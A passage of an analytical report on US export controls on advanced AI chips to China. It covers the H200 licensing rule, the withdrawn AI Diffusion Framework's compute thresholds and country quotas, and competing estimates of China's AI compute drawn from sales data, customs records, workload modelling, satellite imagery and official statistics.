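| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200 exceeds both limits. It belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. The MI325X passes, but its TPP is only 0.4% below the limit. In 2022, the only sign that officials had started from a particular chip, the A100, was a close numerical match. In 2026, BIS named the H200 and MI325X in the rule as examples of chips that qualify, though it did not explain how it chose the numbers.

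TPP alone would sort these four chips the same way. The memory limit would matter if a company paired H200-level arithmetic with Blackwell-level memory, creating a faster version of the H20's design. The limit's role also differs from what the institute had proposed. Memory bandwidth helps determine how BIS reviews an application, while TPP and performance density still determine whether a chip is on the control list.

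Speed is only the first hurdle. The exporter must also respect the 50% volume cap, which it may measure in units or in total performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Besides the laboratory test and the protection for US orders, the rule sets these conditions:

- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
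- The sales must not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users.
- The recipient must screen its own customers and keep barred users, such as military bodies, from reaching the chips remotely.

A chip designed only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was, would fail the first condition. The lighter review also applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to ship H200s there from Taiwan before sending them to China. When they enter the United States, they are subject to a 25% tariff, which Trump announced the day before the rule took effect and tied to his earlier demand for a 25% share of the revenue.

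### How many chips, and at whose expense?

Officials defended the rule in general terms. Trump said it would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said it would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). When BIS explained the rule, it gave no estimate of how much compute the rule would add to China's stock.

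In its December report, the Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 exports would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because they depend on Chinese demand and on how much American developers use 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support but Hopper chips do not.

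This comparison overstates the effect of legal sales, because the export scenarios also assume that China smuggles in some Blackwells, while the starting figure assumes none are smuggled. It also does not describe the policy that BIS adopted a month later, which caps volume.

Supporters of the sales could cite Nvidia's claim that Blackwell is up to 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference to argue that selling the H200 was a minor concession. The institute objected that Nvidia had compared Blackwell at its best with the H200 at its worst. After adjusting for price and for how developers run their models, it found that the two chips were nearly equal on many inference tasks and that Blackwell was up to five times better on others. For training, it estimated that a Chinese developer could use H200s to match an American Blackwell cluster for about 50% more money.

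*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates the cap from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumes that about half were H200s and that 75% of those were in the United States. Half of the US total is about 787,500 chips, and after allowing for error and a few MI325Xs, the paper puts the cap at about one million. The H200 share is uncertain. If it were a third, the same method would give about 540,000 chips instead of 787,500.

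The institute also examined the condition that exports must not come at the expense of US customers. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e, a type of HBM, and a B200 uses eight. Making 100,000 H200s takes 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained (0.75 × 2.3).

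This result, which the institute presents as a maximum, assumes that HBM3e supply is fixed, so every stack used in an H200 is one fewer for a B200. If memory makers could produce half of the extra stacks without cutting other output, the delay would affect 37,500 B200s instead of 75,000. Measured by memory bandwidth, a B200 is worth only about 1.7 H200s, so even with fixed supply the American loss would be 1.25 times the Chinese gain.

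There was good evidence of a shortage. All three major HBM makers had said their 2026 output was sold out, and in March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from H200s to its newer Rubin chips to meet US demand. The evidence was much weaker for existing H200s. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025, and recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some US customers might still have wanted them at the $27,000 reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, since online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. But large buyers negotiate privately, so BIS would need company records to find out whether they did.

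### How many H200s reached China?

Despite demand and Washington's approval of sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, Beijing held back most imports. As early as January, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. One source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and others described small quantities arriving through intermediaries. This suggests that at least several tens of thousands had reached the mainland, but the reports give no total. In July, the technology publication The Information had reported that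 China might approve fewer than 200,000 of the chips.

Nvidia's revenue provides a partial check on the sources' number for the Hong Kong stock. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s. The Hong Kong stock would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so unless the sources' number is too high, Nvidia must have sold most of it in earlier quarters or not yet booked it as revenue. The revenue also doesn't show how many chips crossed into the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a warehouse there already counts as exported to China, though no mainland company can yet use it on site.

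On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions are a plausible cause. The halt came in the same week as BIS's rule on remote access, but nothing on record connects the two.

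Chinese firms were meanwhile buying another product that complies with the limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200. That is more than twice as many units as in the 2025 H20 order. At list prices, the cards total more than $35 billion, or about $11,700 each, close to what the H20 had cost.

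## How did estimates of training compute become limits on models and countries?

The limits on TPP and memory bandwidth apply to individual chips. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 included country quotas and a control on model weights, both aimed at the large amounts of computing needed to train a leading model. BIS dropped the framework before companies had to comply with it, so the quotas and the weight control were never tested in practice.

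### Two ways to estimate a training run

If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, an outsider can estimate the compute with this formula:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The chip performs 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. It then goes backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes the same derivation in a technical note on how exporters should count operations.

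Estimates of training compute include only the parameters that a model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token, so using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve over the whole run. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. When a developer doesn't report utilisation, Epoch AI uses a figure from comparable models of the same period. The analyst also has to know the number format, because it affects the peak speed.

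Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, for an outsider to estimate its training compute with both methods. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 30.84 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision and roughly 40% utilisation.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
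| Chips and time | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 0.40 | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The hardware estimate is 16% higher. Some of the gap probably comes from work that the first formula leaves out, such as the operations that compare tokens with one another, and from chip-hours spent on restarts or later training. An outsider who did not know the utilisation and used Epoch AI's range for it would have estimated between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25, which is close enough for most purposes.

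Few leading developers publish this much. In one Epoch AI analysis of what drives compute growth, only 22 models had utilisation estimates. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is better known. These estimates are the weakest kind of evidence on whether compute predicts capability, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

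Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* grades estimates by confidence, with error bands of a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Even with the narrowest band, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 operations covers a range from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below a legal limit of 10^26. Developers can count their own operations and would know whether they needed a licence, but an outsider often couldn't check.

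### The largest runs, then and now

In May 2024, eight months before the framework, Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as the best summary of growth in training compute. Public estimates then put the largest known run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would take one doubling, or about five months at fivefold annual growth. Google had announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, so a developer on that trend would have reached 10^26 before BIS published its rule.

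The growth estimate has changed little since then. As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about five times the rule's threshold. xAI released the model in July 2025, six months after the rule.

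More than a year later, Grok 4 still had the highest estimated training compute of any model, although at the earlier rate of growth the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either companies have made larger runs without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their compute, or growth has slowed.

### The control on model weights

Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS reasoned that a single theft could be irreversible, since the thief could copy the weights and send them anywhere. It therefore required a licence to export closed weights (those the developer has not published) to any country if training took 10^26 operations or more. BIS would refuse most applications by default.

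Under an exception, companies from the United States and 18 listed allies that met security conditions could hold the weights in most of the world, but not in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. For example, an Indian company that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model in India on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a partner in Malaysia.

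BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, saying that more training compute generally goes with better performance when the model design is fixed. It attributed the evidence to "leading AI researchers" without naming them or any dataset. Compute is also a practical measure because developers budget it before training starts, whereas they can test capability only afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from May 2024, had already observed that regulators were increasingly using compute thresholds to identify models of potential concern.

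BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered such models too, so controlling them would not work. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, at 10^26, would make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten US security. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10^26 operations as the level above which developers had to report to the government. That order is a likely source for the number, but BIS quoted it for the definition of model weights and not for the threshold.

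The count included fine-tuning and, in some cases, generating synthetic data. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. For example, a company might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on text generated by an older private model that had taken 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The total would be at least 1.2 × 10^26, and the new model would need a licence.

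### Why open-weight models were exempt

BIS did not control open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It knew of no such model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It thought that, for the time being, their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks.

This exemption meant that the threshold for closed models could rise as developers published better open-weight models, as The National Law Review explained. There is little point in guarding weights that are no better than those anyone can download. Suppose someone released an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match with the best published methods. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then no longer need a licence. If researchers later found a way to match the open model with half the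 compute, the limit would stay at 3 × 10^26, because BIS did not want better algorithms to take away an exemption.

A company could also build on an open-weight model without a licence as long as it added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the number needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. The 25% limit was higher if matching that model took more than 10^26 operations. BIS's explanation of the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 instead of 2.5 × 10^25.

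### From a training run to a country quota

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed for 90 days performs:

990 trillion × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds = 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 H100s. It takes about 43,000 at 30% utilisation and about 26,000 at 50%. Export controls can affect who can assemble such a cluster. BIS set several limits for countries that were neither listed allies nor under a US arms embargo. Commentators call these countries the middle tier, which includes India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore.

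| Limit for middle-tier countries | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| One country that has given security assurances | up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The country quota of 790 million TPP equals about 49,900 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* rounds this to 50,000 high-end chips. Because the quota was in TPP, newer chips would have used it up faster, and it would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

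A country's total compute could exceed its quota. A company that accepted BIS's security requirements could become a validated end user, with a separate and much larger allocation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives that allocation as up to 320,000 chips through 2027. Several such companies could operate in the same country, and BIS confirmed that their chips would not count against the country's quota. Validated companies from the United States and its listed allies could instead place up to 7% of their total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

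All nine quarterly steps in the company allocation are exact multiples of 15.825 million TPP, which is within 0.05% of 1,000 times the H100's rating. The steps therefore correspond to 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 H100s and so on, up to 320,000. Officials almost certainly set the steps in numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. This numerical match is stronger than the one between the 2022 threshold and the A100.

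### What could a country train within its quota?

If a single developer had all 50,000 H100s in one cluster, a 90-day run at 40% utilisation would use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1.5 times the threshold for model weights. With a doubled quota, it would use 3.1 × 10^26. The developer could also train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4x a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A nine-month run on the basic quota would use 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as was used to train Grok 4.

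These are upper limits, because many buyers would have shared the quota and BIS would have examined each large order. The quota also had to last until the end of 2027. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they would reach about 3 × 10^28 FLOP by then, about 60 times what the nine-month run could reach. A middle-tier country might have trained a leading model early in the period but would have fallen far behind by the end. This roughly fits BIS's stated aim of letting these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

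BIS did not explain how it arrived at 790 million. It said the country quotas would limit diversion and encourage companies to seek validated status. It gave more detail on the company allocations, which it based on "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and how quickly those clusters would grow. BIS intended each allocation to be about 12 months behind the leading edge.

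The company allocations therefore show roughly how much computing power BIS expected the leading developers to need. If each allocation was a year behind those needs, the developers needed about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and would need about 320,000 in 2026. The allocation grows eightfold in two years, or 2.8x a year. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's figure of 1.4x a year for longer training runs gives about 4x a year, which is at the lower end of the growth rate Epoch AI published in May 2024. BIS may have used Epoch AI's data, but nothing in the rule shows that it did, and two analyses of the same industry could easily agree.

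BIS's forecast now looks low. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100e, nearly five times the cluster size that BIS had expected for that year. The comparison is rough because a company may not use a whole data centre for one training run.

### The case against compute limits

Algorithms improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a better model each year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three annually, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25, far below the threshold. BIS accepted part of this point, writing that closed developers' private methods already got more capability out of the same compute and that it would consider better measures if they became available.

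One reply is that companies with the largest clusters can use the better methods too, so the largest runs will still tend to produce the most capable models. This supports the rule as a way to keep the United States ahead, which is one purpose BIS gave in it. BIS also gave the purpose of keeping specific capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, from people who would misuse them. The reply is weak there because the compute needed for a given capability falls every year.

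Developers have also moved compute away from the initial training run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many users. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. BIS anticipated some of this shift by including fine-tuning and synthetic data in its 10^26 count, but the count excludes the compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

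A quota measured in TPP has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6x. Because TPP leaves out memory and interconnect, a country could have gained a lot of inference capacity without using more of its quota. The framework did account for memory elsewhere, by having reviewers consider whether memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 GB/s when exporters gave notice of slower chips bound for China. This provision came three months before the H20 notice, but it treated bandwidth as a factor in review rather than a limit.

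A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by 2030, depending on how investment grows. A control that BIS meant for the few most advanced models would then apply to many ordinary ones. The floating exemption partly addressed this, but it tied the threshold to the best open-weight model, so a Chinese company could have loosened the US control by releasing a better one. BIS set quotas only up to 2027 and planned to review later years annually.

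Other critics were more concerned with how middle-tier countries would respond. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued that the quotas gave these countries a reason to build on open-source AI, to which China contributed the most. Some defenders answered that the quotas would have little effect on most countries, since most data centres were in the United States and allied countries. CSIS thought this greatly understated the effect on countries such as Malaysia, which had been on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

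SemiAnalysis argued in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the rules were justified if AI would soon decide whether the United States kept its dominant position, but that they would harm American competitiveness for little gain if AI's economic effects came slowly. It also noted that the earlier controls leaked badly because buyers in unrestricted countries re-exported Nvidia chips to China. A worldwide licence requirement addressed that problem whether or not 10^26 was the right number.

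### Withdrawal

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It did not criticise compute as a measure of capability, the 10^26 threshold or the estimates behind the quotas. The same day, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and on diversion.

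BIS promised a replacement. When reports later suggested that the old rule might return, the Commerce Department called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. But officials kept adding up TPP across many chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does so with a threshold of only about 1.5% of the former country quota.

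## How much AI compute does China hold?

Published estimates of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from about 1.1 million to 2.8 million H100e, or roughly 5% to 14% of the world total. Much of the gap arises because some researchers count only the chips that Chinese companies bought openly, while others add smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### Chip sales and company accounts

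The most common method starts with chipmakers' sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter of 2025. At an average price of about $12,000, that is roughly 383,000 chips, which at 0.15 H100e per chip add about 57,000 H100e to China's stock. At $10,000, the same revenue would mean 460,000 chips and 69,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides AI chips among their owners using analysts' estimates, company disclosures, capital spending and studies of individual data centres. It estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25%, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

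The 5% figure counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. It excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. Epoch AI (2026) has since updated the live dataset. In April 2026, it corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 5%, then added estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips. The dataset also tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers run their models on chips owned by others.

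The first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes in more. It has four components, all in H100e:

| Component | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
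| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The second part of the article gives this total as about 2.7 million, but the components add up to slightly more than 2.8 million.

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the estimate. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nearly every one it sold belongs in the Chinese count. But it sold the A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share. Total compute also depends heavily on the mix of chips. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 H800s, but the H20s together provide only twice as much compute as the H800s.

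ChinaTalk's conversion for AMD's MI308X looks wrong. It counts 32,500 of the chips as 21,523 H100e, which implies a TPP of about 10,500 per chip. That is more than twice 4,800, the limit above which AMD would have needed a full licence to sell them to China. Correcting the conversion would lower the total by less than 1%.

The overall range is a bigger problem. Its ends are the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. All four components are unlikely to be at their lowest at once, so if their errors are independent, a 90% range for the total would be narrower, at roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. However, ChinaTalk says it is confident in the result only to within an order of magnitude, a much weaker claim than the published range.

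### Customs records

Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's imports dataset. An analyst can therefore estimate China's compute by tracking chip shipments from Taiwan and adding the chips China makes itself.

Using this method, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. 何 reported that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip had about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere.

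Customs categories do not match AI hardware exactly. The Federal Reserve staff paper *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up trade under three codes that cover servers, graphics processors and related parts. It warns that the total may be too high, because the codes include other products, or too low, because some AI goods fall under other codes.

Two countries can also file the same shipment under different codes. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under one of the three codes, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports to the United States under the same code. Across all three codes, the United States recorded $12.9 billion and Taiwan $13.3 billion, so the $5 billion gap under the single code was probably due to differences in classification rather than missing trade.

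Chips may also cross several borders. Mexico imports goods in these categories and exports them to the United States, so an analyst who adds up every country's imports will count some chips twice.

Single months in the same data are hard to interpret. Imports to China and Hong Kong under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, just before the US government imposed its H20 licence requirement. Buyers may have been stockpiling, but the timing could be a coincidence, and the codes are too broad to show how much of the increase was H20s.

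### Counting from workloads

For the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a different writer estimated how much computing Chinese AI services and developers need, without first seeing the supply figure. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up all inference, from chatbots to surveillance. This comes to 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Divide by 55%, the assumed share of inference chips that are busy at any moment, to get 431,000 H100e.
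3. Estimate training at 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip works for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, this requires 128,000 H100e.
4. Add the two to get about 558,000 H100e, then divide by 20%, the assumed share of all purchased chips that are in use. The result is 2.8 million.

The largest inference category is business use, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk based this estimate on OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers and guesses for other American companies, assuming that Chinese demand was 40% of the US level. The roughly 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e because their questions are short. ChinaTalk was least sure of the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems, because almost no public information exists on military use.

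The training figure of 298 million hours starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. The author raised DeepSeek's number by half, suspecting that Chinese developers understate their compute, and then extrapolated to other developers. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed, 298 million hours is about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That would mean all of China used slightly less compute for training in a year than xAI used for the single run that produced Grok 4. Either Chinese developers were far behind the largest American runs or the estimate is too low.

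Most of the 2.8 million comes from step 4, which appears to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips idle between runs. The chips in use are the 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their total of 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published estimate.

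Even without this problem, the result depends mostly on the assumed rate of whole-fleet use. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a stock of anywhere from 5.6 million (at 10%) to 1.9 million (at 30%). The close match between the supply and demand figures is therefore weak evidence that either is right, even though the two authors worked separately.

### Reconciling the figures

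| Estimate | Date or period | Result for China | Domestic chips | Smuggled chips | Rented chips | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of world compute | Huawei only | No | No | Stock |
| Epoch AI, imports | 2022 to mid-2026 | About 10% of world compute | Yes | Only where customs data reveal them | No | Flow, added up over the period |
| ChinaTalk, supply | About the end of 2025 | 2.7 to 2.8 million H100e | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stock, plus rented access |
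| ChinaTalk, demand | About the end of 2025 | 2.8 million H100e | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stock inferred from use |

The demand estimate includes every kind of chip because a workload counts wherever it runs.

The first three rows are more consistent than they seem. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips from Epoch AI's data. Together these figures come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million, which is close to the ownership result. Smaller Chinese makers add about 200,000, and smuggled chips add 660,000, according to Epoch AI's later median estimate. This brings China to about 2 million, or 10% of the world total. About a million rented chips account for most of the remaining gap with ChinaTalk's figure.

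The match at 10% is partly luck, since the imports data cover an extra half year and may miss many smuggled chips. It does suggest that no large category is missing from one count and present in another, but the shared inputs could still be wrong. If Epoch AI has misjudged Huawei's sales, for instance, the first three rows will all be off in the same direction.

Differences in scope also explain why published ratios of American to Chinese compute vary so much. 何 noted that Epoch AI had earlier put the US share at about 75% at the end of 2025, which is about 15 times the Chinese ownership share of 5%. The customs-based shares give a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027 unless enforcement tightens. That projection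 compares compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

These figures go out of date quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity in existence on any given day is less than a year old. A count of imports since 2022 can therefore serve as a rough measure of the stock, and a figure for the end of 2025 is a poor guide to the end of 2026.

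### Lists of computing clusters

Researchers can also add up the capacity of individual sites. The Federal Reserve economists used Epoch AI's list of known AI clusters, which covers an estimated 10% to 20% of world capacity. By July 2025, the Chinese clusters on the list totalled 359 quintillion operations per second, equal to about 363,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The American clusters totalled 1,401 quintillion.

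The economists describe the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the list includes only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. For example, the Chinese total rose by about 10 quintillion operations per second between December 2024 and July 2025, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, but one building that Huawei opened in Inner Mongolia in June 2025 probably holds nearly twice that much.

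China has about 18% of the capacity on the list, more than three times its share in the ownership data. The list gives a lower bound on how much compute China holds but not on its share, because it also misses most American capacity, and apparently a larger fraction of it than of Chinese capacity.

### One data centre in detail

That building is part of Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its compute without access to the site, starting with satellite images of the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers below can draw.

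The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't house powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate. They estimated that the four finished buildings in the other two zones could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concludes from satellite images that three of the four buildings were in use by August 2026. At one, water vapour seemed to hang above a cooling tower. At others, the fans left coloured ghosts in the image, which happens when something moves while a satellite records different colours. The paper also mentions cars parked outside one building.

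A building may have power for more servers than it contains. Researchers at Epoch AI therefore multiplied the three working buildings' power capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger area, and got 170 megawatts.

To estimate which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had equipped each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. They rated the 910C at about 0.76 H100e and estimated a total of 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

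Horinger has about 7% as much compute as the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the top of the interval, the figure would be only about 12%. Another Epoch AI estimate from November put the largest site at 1.5 million H100e, which would lower Horinger's figure to about 5%.

The images show a good deal about power but very little about chips, because the roof would look the same if Huawei had filled a building with something other than the Ascends it was selling at the time. The researchers took the mix of chips from Epoch AI's sales estimates, so the Horinger figure is not an independent test of those estimates, but it is useful for checking whether they are plausible. Horinger would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is believable for one of Huawei's main sites.

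Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly one that ByteDance uses, holds 123,000 H100e, more than Horinger. Together, the two sites would make up only about a tenth of a national stock of 2 million H100e. Researchers would have to find and measure many more sites by satellite to produce a national total.

### Chinese official totals

Chinese officials also publish totals. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. The figure doesn't specify a number format, so outsiders can't convert it to a chip count with confidence. It equals about 1.6 million H100s if the officials counted 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones.

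Regional figures suggest that the compute is measured at 16-bit precision. According to Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia had 277,000 petaflops of AI compute, roughly as much as xAI's Colossus 1. That would equal 280,000 H100s at 16 bits, but only 140,000 at 8 bits. The 16-bit figure fits better because Colossus 1 has 200,000 chips, some of them newer than the H100.

If so, the official total of 1.6 million falls between Epoch AI's original ownership count and the same count with smuggled chips added. Officials would have little reason to exclude smuggled chips, or to know which chips were smuggled, but the speech includes no breakdown to compare with Epoch AI's figures.

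The official figures don't always agree. Trivium China put Inner Mongolia's share of national AI compute at about 17%. China Daily reported that the region had 297,000 petaflops of AI compute as of May 2026 and put its share of the national total at about one-seventh, or 14%. The one-seventh share may refer to all computing, including ordinary servers.

Announcements about new sites need even more care. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) covers a campus that the energy company Envision "designed to deliver" one million petaflops, with room for up to a million AI chips. That capacity would equal nearly two-thirds of the official national total for 2025. Envision had finished the buildings, but the figure is for what they could hold. Adding such capacities to the national stock would count chips that nobody has yet made or bought.

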